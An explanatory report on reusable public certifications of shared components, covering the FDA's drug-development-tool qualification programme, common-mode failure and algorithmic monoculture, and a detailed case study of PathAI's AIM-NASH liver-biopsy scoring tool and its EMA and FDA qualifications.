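# Reusable public certifications of AI components and the risk of shared failure

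## What a reusable certification is and how shared components fail together

A reusable public certification is an approval that organisations other than the applicant may rely on. A regulator or other certifier examines a component once, such as a computer model, a program or a measuring device, and publishes its decision that the component is acceptable for a stated use. Anyone with the same use can then cite that decision instead of proving again that the component is acceptable. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for some of the tools that companies use to test drugs and medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for some aircraft software, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for encryption modules. The practice now extends to AI. AIM-NASH is the first AI tool that the FDA qualified for use in any sponsor's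 liver-disease trials.

A determination is a published decision by a regulator or certifier that a component is acceptable for a stated use. Depending on the field, agencies call it a qualification, an acceptance, a validation or an authorisation. A certified component is the model, program, device or service that a determination covers, together with the workflow the determination prescribes. The workflow includes the component's inputs, its equipment, the human checks, and what people do with the output. A relying party is an organisation that uses a certified component on the basis of somebody else's determination. Relying parties save work and may get a better tool than they would have built, but they also all receive any fault that the examiner missed.

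### Private approval and public determination

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps towards a robust AI* (2024) defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, or its staff, systems or products, meets objective standards. Certification does not by itself imply sharing, since the attestation may be useful only to the applicant.

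The FDA's older practice with drug-development tools was private in this sense. According to its *DDT Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency used to accept tools separately for each sponsor (the company behind the drug) and each drug. Sponsors typically did not make their tools public, and they gathered enough data to justify one use in one setting. Often nobody found out whether the tool would have worked for other drugs.

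A public determination lets people other than the original applicant rely on the result. Under the U.S. Code's *Qualification of drug development tools*, any person may use a qualified tool, within the approved purpose, to support a drug application, even if the tool's developer doesn't know about the drug. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) made a similar change for aircraft software. Until then, developers had no procedure for reusing accepted data in another company's project. They resubmitted the data and repeated the work for each system, or traced everything back to an earlier approval and argued that it still held. Now the FAA can issue an acceptance letter for a component such as an operating system or a communication protocol. Later users who leave the component unchanged and stay within the letter's limits don't need the FAA to review its data again, unless a safety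 or performance concern arises.

A reusable certification gives the relying party a narrower assurance than the name may suggest. The FAA stresses in its letters that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other, and the new user still has to assess safety and performance in its own aircraft. The FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) likewise leaves the threshold for approving a device unchanged, whichever qualified tool produced the data. Qualification settles whether the tool is fit for a particular job but leaves the rest of the application undecided.

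### The decision, the evidence and the licence

A "public" certification may mean that the decision is public, that the evidence is public, or that anyone can have the component. In the FDA's device-tool programme, the decision is public, and the agency intends to accept the tool from any manufacturer that uses it as approved. The FDA publishes only a general summary of the evidence, which discusses the evidence's strength and the tool's advantages and limitations. It gets the developer's written permission first to avoid disclosing proprietary information. The programme does not limit licence terms or fees, so a company can own a tool that every manufacturer may rely on, even though outsiders cannot fully inspect it and others must pay to use it.

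Other schemes differ in what they disclose. For drug-development tools, the statute directs the FDA to publish developers' submissions, including data, but not trade secrets from drug applications. The FAA allows a developer to put source code in escrow, where certification staff can examine it but buyers do not receive a copy. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes an early case in which a firm called DVSI won acceptance for a module that digitises and compresses radio speech. DVSI kept control of the module's distribution, and other radio makers could use the software under a business arrangement with the firm.

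A relying party that sees only a summary may be unable to tell how closely its own case resembles the ones the examiner tested. Relying parties that use the same licensor also share a commercial risk as well as a technical one, which is presumably why the FAA requires developers to maintain data that would support the component if they went out of business.

### What a determination has to state

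A bare "approved" is of little use to a stranger who wants to build on it. The text of a usable determination covers at least the following:

- The component and its exact version. In NIST's *Validated Modules*, the public list of approved encryption modules, each entry gives the version or part number and, where relevant, the operating environment. This reflects the version lock, the rule that a determination covers only the version examined. The FAA applies the rule strictly: after any change the acceptance letter no longer holds, and the component has to win acceptance again as part of a project. Retraining an AI model is a change in this sense even if the product keeps its name.
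- The workflow. Moving DVSI's module to different hardware would have meant some requalification, although the software was the same. By the same reasoning, a model that passed with a physician checking each output has not passed without the physician.
- The context of use, which is the exact purpose and conditions for which the determination holds. For device tools the FDA wants this to cover what the tool measures, who uses it and how, at which stage of development, and the limits on patients, inputs and setting.
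- The evidence, or a summary with the weaknesses left in. The FAA's data sheet for a reusable component includes open problem reports alongside its functions and assumptions.
- An expiry date or a date for review. NIST moves certificates more than five years old to a historical list. Federal agencies should keep those modules out of new systems, but may go on using them in old ones after weighing the risk. A module that borrows functions from another module joins the list when the other one does, whatever its own date.
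- The terms of revocation, meaning the withdrawal or suspension of a determination. The FDA may rescind a drug-tool qualification when new information calls its basis into question, and nobody may cite a revoked NIST certificate as proof of compliance.

Revocation does little good if the people running the component never hear about it. The FAA therefore requires the developer to keep a list of every company that buys or uses the component, and requires the developer and users to set up a way to share reports of problems found in service. NIST's list may omit vendors who have built a validated module into their own products, so a customer could be relying on a certificate without knowing that it exists.

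### What sharing gains

The most obvious benefit of a reusable certification is that one review replaces many. FDA review teams used to re-evaluate the data behind a device tool for each submission. Now, once the FDA qualifies a tool, they accept it for its context of use and spend their time on the device. Duplicate reviews also occur between countries, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists lower duplicate compliance costs and easier access to foreign markets among firms' reasons for certifying AI systems.

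Some of the effort saved by reviewing a component only once can go into making that review more thorough. If forty separate reviews would take 100 hours each, a single review of 1,000 hours is ten times as long and still saves three-quarters of the labour. The FDA may ask for more evidence when a tool is for many types of device than when it is for one, partly because of the possible consequences of accepting an inaccurate tool. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argued similarly that one operating system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that less expert administrators have configured. But a single review is not automatically more thorough. If the agency spends only 100 hours on it, all forty firms inherit whatever it missed.

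Results also become easier to compare. When two trials measure patients with the same tool, an apparent difference between the drugs is less likely to come from a difference in measurement. However, a bias in the tool is harder to spot by comparing trials, since all of them share it. Small firms also gain access to validated tools. Validating a tool may cost a company with one product as much as a company with fifty, and the small company may be able to afford a licence but not the study. That depends on the licence fee, which the certifier may not control.

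### Common-mode failure and monoculture

A common-mode failure is the failure of several systems at once from one shared cause. Engineers also call this a common-cause failure, though strictly the two terms differ slightly. In Electropedia, an international technical vocabulary, the entry *common cause failures* (2015) covers failures of supposedly independent items that result from a single cause. The entry *common mode failure* (2014) adds that the items fail in the same manner. Forty copies of a program that all give the same wrong answer meet both definitions.

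The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes the underlying fault from the event that triggers it. A fault can remain harmless in every copy for years until an unusual input, a particular date or a new update triggers it. An identical spare is poor protection because it contains the same fault and is likely to meet the same trigger. One defence is a dissimilar fallback, a backup built differently from the main system so that one fault is less likely to disable both. Another is staged release, in which the developer sends an update to a few users first and to the rest only after it has worked.

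A monoculture exists when many actors depend on the same component or close copies of it. The word comes from agriculture, where one pathogen can destroy a field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied it to decision-makers who all rely on one algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) widened it to include systems built in similar ways, for instance from the same training data or the same underlying model. Under the wider definition, firms with different AI products could still form a monoculture.

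Error correlation is the degree to which two systems fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. If two tools are each wrong on 2% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong together on 0.04% of cases. If both are wrong together on 1% of cases, the second tool is a much weaker check on the first, because it is right on only half of the cases the first gets wrong instead of 98% of them.

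### Forty firms, with and without a shared tool

Suppose forty firms each build their own tool, and each tool has an independent 2% chance of serious failure in a given year. If all forty switch to one certified tool with a 0.5% yearly chance of serious failure, each firm's risk falls, but any serious failure of the tool affects all forty firms at once.

| | Forty separate tools | One certified tool |
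|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm has a failure this year | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected number of firms failing per year | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails this year | about 55% | 0.5% |
| Chance that ten or more firms fail this year | about 5 in a billion | 1 in 200 |

The expected numbers are 40 × 0.02 and 40 × 0.005. For ten or more failures among separate tools, the binomial formula gives

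$$\sum_{k=10}^{40}\binom{40}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{40-k}\approx 5\times 10^{-9}.$$

With the shared tool, either no firm fails or all forty do, so the chance that ten or more fail is the chance that the tool fails. Sharing cuts the expected number of failures to a quarter but makes a mass failure about a million times more likely.

The expected number of failures matters because it tracks the total harm over a long period. Over 200 years the separate tools would produce about 160 failures and the shared tool about 40. The expected number also reflects each firm's own risk, which drops from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 whatever happens to the others, so a firm considering only its own interests has good reason to switch.

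The chance of a mass failure matters because all 40 failures would happen at once. When one firm's tool breaks, its customers can go to the other 39 firms, and repair staff and regulators have only one problem to handle, but when all 40 break, customers have nowhere else to go. If the total loss grows in proportion to the number of firms affected, the shared tool is four times better. If the loss grows much faster, separate tools can be better.

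A shared tool also gives people fewer serious failures to learn from. In twenty years the forty separate tools would produce about 16, enough to show roughly how risky such tools are. The certified tool would most likely produce none. But a shared tool with a 2% yearly risk, the same as the tools it replaced, would also have no failures in twenty years about two times in three. Twenty years without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the 0.5% figure is right, and the case for the tool depends heavily on the original examination.

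The gap in the table's last row depends on the separate tools failing independently. If all forty firms instead built on one underlying model, and that model had a 0.1% yearly chance of a fault that disables every product using it, the chance of ten or more failures would be at least 1 in 1,000 even before any tool was certified. Moving to the certified tool would then multiply that chance by at most five, rather than by a million.

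In the farming analogy, monoculture brings good ordinary years and a rare disaster. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that it can make the ordinary years worse too. In their model, two firms hire from one pool of candidates, in random order, and each can use its own judgement or a shared ranking that is more accurate. Under fairly mild conditions, there are cases where each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two hires together would be better if both firms used their own judgement. The firm that picks second gets the runner-up from the list the first firm used, whereas an independent ranking would have reassessed the remaining candidates. This result requires firms that compete for the same candidates, so it does not carry over directly to forty laboratories using one measuring tool, which do not take measurements away from each other.

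Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the critics have overstated the harm, and they warn against settling the matter by a quick comparison with crops. One of their main arguments is that because the number of jobs is roughly fixed, a shared algorithm changes who gets hired but leaves about as many people without work as before. This argument does not apply to a measuring tool, because forty firms can all receive the same wrong reading without anyone getting a correct one in exchange. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to later work. They also suggest that a single algorithm may make discrimination and other faults easier to detect, which seems to apply better to measuring tools. Complaints from forty users of one product can reveal a pattern that would stay hidden across forty products, provided that the fault occurs often enough for someone to complain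 before it does serious damage.

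## The US programme that qualifies drug-development tools for any sponsor

Before a sponsor can show that a drug works, it has to persuade the FDA that it is measuring the right thing. Most sponsors do this in their own drug application. Since 2007 the FDA has also examined some measuring tools separately from any one drug, so that other sponsors can use them. Congress put this practice into law in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

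Most of the evidence on how the programme works concerns biomarkers. A biomarker is a measurable characteristic of the body, such as the level of an enzyme in the blood, that indicates health, disease or a response to treatment. Section 507 also covers clinical outcome assessments, such as questionnaires about symptoms, and any other method the FDA finds useful. The biomarkers with the most at stake are surrogate endpoints, which trials measure in place of the benefit patients care about. If bone density reliably predicts fractures, a trial of an osteoporosis drug can measure density instead of waiting years for fractures.

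### Three submissions and one decision

A developer makes three submissions, and the FDA can reject any of them. The first, a letter of intent, names the tool and its proposed context of use. For example, the developer of a blood test for liver damage might propose using it to detect early injury in healthy volunteers who take a new drug. The second, a qualification plan, describes the studies that would show whether the test can do this. The third, the full qualification package, contains the results. If the FDA decides the package is fit for review, it reviews the package and decides whether to qualify the tool.

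Only that last decision lets other sponsors rely on the tool. Accepting a letter or a plan means the FDA thinks the project is worth continuing. Under the U.S. Code, declining a submission is not a determination about the tool, and developers can revise a plan and resubmit it.

The FDA may review a full package sooner if the disease is severe or rare, or if patients lack other treatments. It may also consult consortia of companies, universities and patient groups and consider their recommendations. But the regulatory news service AgencyIQ points out that the law sets no deadline for any of the reviews.

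The rules on withdrawal favour the developer over those who rely on the tool. If the FDA rescinds or narrows a qualification, the developer can ask for a meeting before the change takes effect. Section 507 gives no such right to a sponsor in the middle of a trial that uses the tool. The FDA must publish the withdrawal, but it is required to update its public list only twice a year, so a sponsor relying on the list could learn of the problem months late.

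### What a later sponsor no longer has to prove

*The Biomarker Qualification Process*, a set of FDA training slides by Noone, tells developers that sponsors can use a qualified biomarker in several drug programmes without the FDA's drug centre reconfirming that it suits the qualified use. In the liver example, a later sponsor would cite the qualification instead of repeating the studies that link the blood test to liver damage. The FDA's reviewer would accept that link and ask what the test showed about that sponsor's drug.

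The sponsor saves the cost of validating the measurement, which may be large for a new surrogate endpoint and small for a routine safety test.

A sponsor can validate a biomarker privately, within one application. This can be faster and keeps the data confidential, but the next sponsor generally has to start again. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* quotes Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, who recalled seeing one sponsor after another make the same errors. She thought a strong qualification programme could have prevented them.

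### The record to the end of 2025

The most careful count is in *Hurry Up and Wait* (2025), by Collins, Allen and colleagues at the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, which covers the biomarker projects in the FDA's public database as of 1 July 2025. The FDA had accepted 61 of the 99 projects listed. Of those, 30 had not moved past the letter of intent, 18 had reached the qualification plan, five were transferring from the older process, and eight had achieved qualification. The statutory process had produced no qualified biomarkers in eight and a half years, because all eight, the most recent from 2018, had gone through the process that the FDA ran before section 507.

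Collins and colleagues think many of the 30 projects at the first stage are still active, with developers still writing their plans. Developers typically take more than two and a half years to submit a plan.

| Step | Who does the work | FDA's target | Median time | Projects with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the letter of intent | FDA | 3 months | 6 months | 43 |
| Preparation of the qualification plan | Developer | none | 32 months | 16 |
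| Review of the qualification plan | FDA | 6 or 7 months | 14 months | 13 |
| Review of the full package | FDA | 10 months | unknown | none |

Accounts of the programme give different targets for reviewing a plan. Collins and colleagues report that the median review ran seven months over the target, which implies a target of seven months. Pink Sheet gives six months, citing the FDA's guidance of November 2020. Friends of Cancer Research's own summary of the study, *The Biomarker Qualification Program*, gives six months in one place and seven in another. With either target, the median review took at least twice as long as the FDA intended.

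The 2020 guidance doesn't seem to have sped up the first step. Letters took a median of 13.4 months for the 12 projects submitted after it, compared with 5.1 months for the 31 submitted before. Plan reviews after the guidance took a median of 11.9 months, but that figure is based on only ten projects. When a developer had to resubmit, the study counted only the last round, so it understates how long some projects spent with the FDA.

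The three known medians add up to 52 months before a developer is ready to move on to the full package. This total is rough because the medians come from different sets of projects. If the FDA had met its targets for both reviews, it would have saved about 11 months. Developers' preparation accounts for 32 of the 52 months. They may spend some of that time working out what the FDA wants, so clearer advice could matter more than faster reviews.

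Surrogate endpoints have fared worst. They made up only five of the 61 projects, and the four with usable dates took a median of 47 months to produce a plan.

The FDA then qualified three biomarkers in November and December 2025. According to Pink Sheet, they were glutamate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme that indicates liver injury from drugs; AIM-NASH, the AI tool for liver-disease trials; and bone mineral density, as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. Bone density was the first surrogate endpoint to qualify, almost a year later than expected. These three brought the total to 11, and 63 biomarker projects were in development on 1 January 2026. The FDA had qualified none in the previous seven years, so the change is encouraging, but three are too few to tell whether the programme has sped up or several old projects happened to finish together.

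### Who pays and who benefits

Even a fast programme would have trouble attracting developers, because whoever pays for the evidence gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that validating a biomarker costs $12 million and saves each drug programme that uses it $1 million. If forty programmes use it, the industry saves $40 million. But a company with five of those programmes saves only $5 million, so it loses $7 million if it does the work alone. Every company in that position would do better to wait for a competitor to pay.

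Duke-Margolis' *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a policy roadmap for a workshop in July 2026, describes the same problem. First movers pay for the early science, the test and the long-term data before anyone knows whether regulators will find the biomarker useful, and other companies may share in the result.

A firm that sells measuring tools could escape the trap by charging for a licence. Charging each of the forty programmes $500,000 would bring in $20 million and still leave the users better off. In practice, the income is distant and uncertain. At a meeting reported by Pink Sheet, Michael Montalto of Amgen, who had earlier helped take a tool through the process for its developer, said that technology changes so fast that tool companies have no assurance of a market even after five years. Fakhouri added that universities and small technology firms don't want to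 publish information about proprietary tools, and section 507 requires the FDA to publish their submissions. Early versions of the legislation included a separate proprietary pathway, which industry favoured. The FDA opposed it for lack of resources, and John Stone, who worked on the law as a congressional staff member, thought that the excitement faded a little after the pathway was dropped from the bill.

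The FDA's review divisions, which judge individual drugs, are another source of doubt. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) reports that sponsors are unsure whether a division will accept a qualified biomarker without more evidence, particularly when the proposed use is close to the edge of the approved context. In the example above, if sponsors expect a division to ask for the full evidence in three cases out of four, the expected saving falls to $250,000 per programme, or $10 million across all forty. The biomarker would then not be worth its $12 million cost, even if every programme contributed. Doubt about reliance can thus eliminate the value of a shared determination, which free-riding only shifts to sponsors who did not pay for it.

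It is unclear how often divisions ask for more. Friends of Cancer Research relies on reports from its working group, most of whose members came from drug companies, industry bodies and tool developers, which have an interest in easier acceptance. Regulators told Duke-Margolis that two reviews may reach different results because the disease, the drug or the evidence differs, not because reviewers are inconsistent. Firmer evidence comes from analyses, cited by Friends of Cancer Research, in which sponsors rarely used qualified clinical outcome assessments as a trial's main endpoint. This fits the idea that qualification is worth less than the law implies, although sponsors may also have passed over those tools because they measured the wrong thing for their drugs.

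The FDA has a weak incentive too. Drug companies pay user fees that fund the review of their applications, and the FDA commits to performance goals in return. Biomarker qualification has no such funding, so it competes with deadline-driven work for the same specialists. FDA representatives acknowledged at a December 2025 meeting that reviews stall when staff shortages leave experts unavailable, according to Pink Sheet.

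### Proposals for reform in 2026

Friends of Cancer Research wants to replace the FDA's all-or-nothing qualification decision with four tiers. The FDA would first recognise that an instrument or method measures something reliably (tier 1), then that the measurement plausibly relates to a disease (tier 2). Tier 3 would require enough clinical evidence linking the biomarker to outcomes to support uses such as choosing which patients to enrol. Tier 4 would be full qualification, as now. Developers could enter at whichever tier their evidence supported, and the FDA would count a biomarker's earlier use in a single drug programme as support for tier 3. Congress would have to amend section 507, because the law provides for one determination on one complete package.

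The proposal would separate whether a tool measures something accurately from what the measurement means, two questions that the current process tends to combine. A program that counts fat droplets in a liver image may count them accurately whether or not the count predicts who will become ill. Fakhouri similarly suggested that the FDA qualify the measuring method once for everybody, and that each sponsor then show what the measurement means in the disease it is studying. This narrower qualification would be easier to obtain and could be reused more widely, but it would leave more work to the party relying on it.

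Other parts of the plan need no new law. The FDA could publish its questions to developers along with their answers, show developers a draft of its decision, and tell reviewers not to reopen the underlying evidence when a sponsor stays within the context of use. Friends of Cancer Research also wants developers to be able to agree in advance on what evidence would extend a biomarker to a related disease. The FDA has already taken some smaller steps. In February 2026 it revised its outline of what a letter of intent should contain and updated the process for requesting meetings.

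Future funding for qualification is less clear. The law that authorises drug user fees expires in September 2027, and according to FDA minutes, the agency and industry agreed on draft language covering biomarker qualification for the next five-year programme. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the proposed letter, released in August 2026, as promising to bring lessons from biomarker qualification and other initiatives into routine review. Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reports a reserve of fee money for rebuilding the drug-review staff to roughly its 2025 level. This could help indirectly, since qualification draws on the same experts, but neither account mentions a dedicated fund or review deadlines for biomarkers.

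The letter gives more support to a neighbouring programme that helps developers design endpoints for rare diseases. That programme would expand and then become a regular type of FDA meeting. Collins and colleagues note that it takes only endpoints attached to an active drug application, and that taking part may not make an endpoint available to others. Under present plans, the new user-fee money therefore supports private acceptance more definitely than shared determinations.

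Funding could also come from outside the FDA. Duke-Margolis suggests shared investment, common measurement practices and data sets that several companies can reuse. In the earlier example, if forty programmes split the $12 million, each would pay $300,000 to save $1 million. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for many years, argued that after the agency's staff losses, industry, patient groups and professional bodies would have to lead biomarker development for the next few years anyway.

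### The case for a slower route

If a qualified surrogate endpoint does not predict clinical benefit, every sponsor that relies on it may bring an ineffective drug to market with apparently good evidence. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* notes that earlier studies in cancer and other diseases questioned how closely surrogate markers track the clinical outcomes they are supposed to predict.

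The harm from waiting may be modest by comparison. Suppose a surrogate endpoint would serve three drug programmes a year for ten years. An extra year of study would leave three programmes without it, but if that year had a one-in-ten chance of exposing a fault that would have misled all thirty, it would protect three programmes on average. The extra year looks worthwhile because a misled programme can harm patients, while a programme without the surrogate usually has to run a longer trial. An extra year would be harder to justify for a safety test that sponsors use alongside several others.

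It can also help to test a biomarker in one drug programme after another before anyone certifies it for all of them. A fault that appears in the first programme harms one sponsor, and later sponsors can learn from it. Friends of Cancer Research describes this as acceptance by precedent and gives the example of minimal residual disease, the cancer that remains after treatment, which an FDA advisory committee considered in 2024 as a measure for multiple myeloma. But companies often keep what they learn private, especially when a drug fails, so experience builds up more slowly than the number of trials suggests.

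The case for caution justifies demanding evidence, and more of it for surrogate endpoints than for routine safety tests. It does not justify the delays that Collins and colleagues measured, or missing the three-month target for reviewing a letter of intent. Extra time helps only if someone spends it testing the tool, so waiting for an expert to become available does not make a submission safer.

### An AI liver-toxicity model at the first stage

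In 2026 the FDA accepted a letter of intent for an AI model that predicts whether a new drug will injure the liver. The model compares the chemical structure of a drug candidate with those of older drugs whose risk to the liver is known. Sponsors would use it alongside other evidence for small-molecule drugs before the first trials in people. The model entered the qualification programme through ISTAND, a branch for tools that don't fit the established categories, and was the first purely computational tool ISTAND accepted.

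The model is not qualified. The company still has to submit a plan and then a full package, and no sponsor can cite the model as a settled method until the FDA approves that package. At the median pace of the biomarker projects, the FDA would finish reviewing the plan around 2030, with the full package still to come. By then the company may well want to replace the model with a newer one, and would have to show that the evidence still applied.

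Liver injury is a leading reason why companies stop clinical trials, and the FDA considers current modelling inaccurate, so a good tool is needed. But wide use of one tool would create a shared weakness. A model that learns from older drugs is likely to be least reliable for chemicals unlike any of them, and every sponsor working on such a chemical would get its prediction from the same model. The proposed context of use offers some protection, because sponsors would weigh the prediction against other tests. That protection would shrink if a reassuring prediction led them to do fewer of those tests.

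Since September 2026, federal agencies have been replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" under Executive Order 14434. The FDA (2026) now uses the new term for the same technology, though both terms appear on its pages during the transition.

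## AIM-NASH, the first AI tool qualified for any sponsor's liver-disease trials

AIM-NASH has completed the qualification process that the liver-toxicity model has only begun. The program, made by the Boston company PathAI, scores images of liver biopsies in drug trials. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, qualified it in February 2025, and the FDA did in December. Both agencies approved the program together with a way of using it, so it is the closest existing example of a published determination on an AI model and its workflow. Most of the public detail comes from EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) and the company papers the agency published with it.

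The trials concern metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), which doctors called NASH until 2023. Fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, which can lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer. Doctors take a small sample of liver before and after treatment, and a pathologist scores four features of each sample. The scores run from 0 to 3 for steatosis (fat) and lobular inflammation, 0 to 2 for ballooning (swollen, damaged cells), and 0 to 4 for fibrosis (scarring), where 4 is cirrhosis.

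A one-point difference in a pathologist's score can decide a patient's result. Many trials enrol only patients at fibrosis stage 2 or 3, and one common measure of success is an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage while the rest of the disease gets no worse. Yet in one of PathAI's studies, two pathologists scoring the same slide agreed on the fibrosis stage only 62% of the time and on the inflammation score only 45% of the time. Trials often use two pathologists and a third to settle disagreements, which is slow and expensive.

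### From slide to score

A laboratory stains one slice of the biopsy to show cells and fat, and another to show scar tissue. It scans both at 40-times magnification and uploads them to PathAI's online platform. Five models then process the images:

1. The first marks areas that poor preparation, staining or scanning has spoiled.
2. The second labels each pixel of the first slice, for example as fat, inflammation or ballooned cells.
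3. The third labels scar tissue on the other slice and separates diseased scarring from normal structures.
4. The fourth treats the labelled regions as a network of connected parts and converts it into scores for fat, inflammation and ballooning.
5. The fifth does the same for fibrosis.

The pathologist sees the four scores and can switch on coloured overlays that mark where the models found each feature.

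PathAI trained the labelling models on about 6,200 images of each stain, from six MASH trials and three trials in other liver diseases. The EMA reports that 76 pathologists marked features on these images 116,346 times, though it gives the number of pathologists as 59 in its public announcement. PathAI trained the scoring models on a smaller set of images that ten pathologists had scored. These models also estimated how far each of the ten tended to score high or low, and PathAI removed that personal bias from the final tool. This correction cannot remove a bias that all ten share, so if they all slightly underrated early scarring, the tool would too, in every trial that used it.

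The training images also contained little early disease. Fibrosis stages 0 and 1 made up only 18% of the images for the fibrosis model, because MASH trials mostly enrol sicker patients. PathAI compensated by showing the model the rare stages more often, but repeating images helps less than adding new ones would.

### The workflow that the EMA approved

The EMA's context of use covers phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, for choosing patients and judging whether they improved. It does not cover confirming cirrhosis as a trial's final outcome. One central pathologist has to check that the sample is usable, look for other disease, and accept or reject each of the four scores. The laboratory has to use the Aperio AT2 scanner.

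The EMA tightened this wording during its review. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) proposed an aid to "the pathologist". The agency replied that PathAI had to specify which pathologist it meant, and supplied the phrase "a single central pathologist". The change matters because a trial that used several local pathologists would use a workflow the EMA had not assessed.

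Under PathAI's user manual, *AIM-NASH Algorithm for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-Alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2023), a pathologist rejects the tool's score only when disagreeing with it by two points or more. A pathologist who differs by one point accepts the tool's score. A rejected score goes to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists differ, they discuss the case, and the first pathologist's score stands if they still cannot agree. Ballooning has only three grades, so the pathologist can overrule the tool only when it has picked the opposite end of the scale from the pathologist's grade. The rule is meant to keep individual habits out of the results, and it probably does, but it also stops pathologists from correcting the one-stage errors that decide whether a patient counts as improved.

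The software only partly enforces the scanner requirement. According to the manual, it blocks images from an incompatible vendor's scanner, but if only the scanner type is wrong, it shows a warning and continues. A laboratory could therefore use a scanner that the determination doesn't cover and still receive a normal-looking score.

### How PathAI tested it

The main study used 1,501 biopsies from trials of obeticholic acid, pegbelfermin and semaglutide. Two expert pathologists set a reference score for each biopsy, with a third to break ties. At least three pathologists from a group of eight also scored each biopsy by hand, and one from a separate group of six scored it with AIM-NASH. PathAI then tested whether the scores made with the tool agreed with the reference about as well as the manual scores did.

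It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce. Bigger disagreements count for more:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\text{total distance between the two sets of scores}}{\text{total distance expected by chance}}$$

For fibrosis, the scores made with the tool differed from the reference scores by a total of 529 stages across 1,429 biopsies. By chance, they would have differed by about 1,526 stages, so kappa is 1 − 529/1,526, or 0.65.

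The tool had to be non-inferior to manual scoring, meaning not much worse. PathAI set the margin at 0.1, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa had to stay above −0.1. That margin is generous for inflammation, where manual scoring reached a kappa of only 0.30, but the tool did not need it for any feature.

| Feature | With the tool | Manual | Difference (95% interval) | Tool with no pathologist |
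|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.636 |

The tool clearly improved accuracy on inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which pathologists disagree most, but made no real difference on fat or scarring.

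AIM-NASH made scoring more consistent. When laboratories rescanned the same slide at the same site, the tool gave the same score 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. Across three sites, its scores matched 85% to 91% of the time, still far above the agreement between pathologists. Less random variation should allow smaller trials, one of the benefits the EMA expects.

The comparison with individual pathologists makes the tool look better than it should, however. In a real trial, AIM-NASH and one pathologist replace a panel of three, so the EMA considered the comparison with individuals less relevant. In an additional PathAI analysis against panel scores, the tool stayed within the margin but did slightly worse than the panel. The EMA also cites a 2021 study by Sanyal and colleagues in which two expert panels scored the same 100 biopsies. On three of the four features, all but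 ballooning, the panels agreed with each other more than the tool's users agreed with the reference. This is only a rough guide because the two comparisons used different biopsies, but it gives little support to the claim in the company's press release (PathAI, 2025) that the tool is "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists".

Publishing the evidence lets outsiders find mistakes in it. PathAI first told the EMA that two well-known earlier studies had used the same type of kappa as its own study. It corrected this in its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* of January 2024, explaining that those studies had used a type that tends to give higher values. The EMA's final opinion, adopted a year later, still contains the error. The error counts against the tool because it makes the older results look better than they were, and it does not affect the main study.

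The overall kappa for fibrosis also obscures poor performance at stage 1. Of the 170 biopsies that the reference pathologists put at stage 1, users of the tool agreed on only 59 (35%), while manual readers agreed on 60%. The tool's users put 34 of the 170 at stage 0 and 77 at stage 2 or 3, where those patients could have entered a typical trial. At stage 3 the tool did better than manual scoring, matching the reference on 79% of biopsies against 67%. The tool's users put 944 biopsies at stage 2 or 3, almost the same as the reference total of 943, but 140 of the 944 were at other stages by the reference. The EMA thought it debatable whether the stage 1 result was due to chance or a systematic fault. A systematic fault looks more likely, because the gap with manual readers was 25 percentage points on 170 biopsies and stage 1 was among the stages with the fewest training images.

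### The European and American decisions

| | EMA | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| First submission | October 2020 | April 2020 |
| Decision | Adopted 27 February 2025 | Announced 8 December 2025 |
| Time taken | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 7 months |
| Finding on accuracy | Similar to manual scoring on fat and scarring, better on inflammation and ballooning | Similar to individual pathologists |
| Pathologist's role | One central pathologist accepts or rejects each score | Pathologists accept or reject the scores and are fully responsible for the final interpretation |

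The two agencies reached much the same result. The FDA took longer, partly because of the qualification plan, which PathAI had submitted in five versions by March 2023. The EMA gave formal advice on the study design in 2021 and received the finished evidence in June 2023. It then sent two rounds of questions and held a seven-week public consultation.

They differ more in the information they give later users. The EMA's opinion is 71 pages long and discusses failed tests, including one in which the ballooning overlays missed their target for finding ballooned cells. FDA (2025), the agency's announcement, covers the validation in one sentence. A sponsor that wants to know how the tool performs on early fibrosis will find this in the European papers, even if it plans to apply only in the United States.

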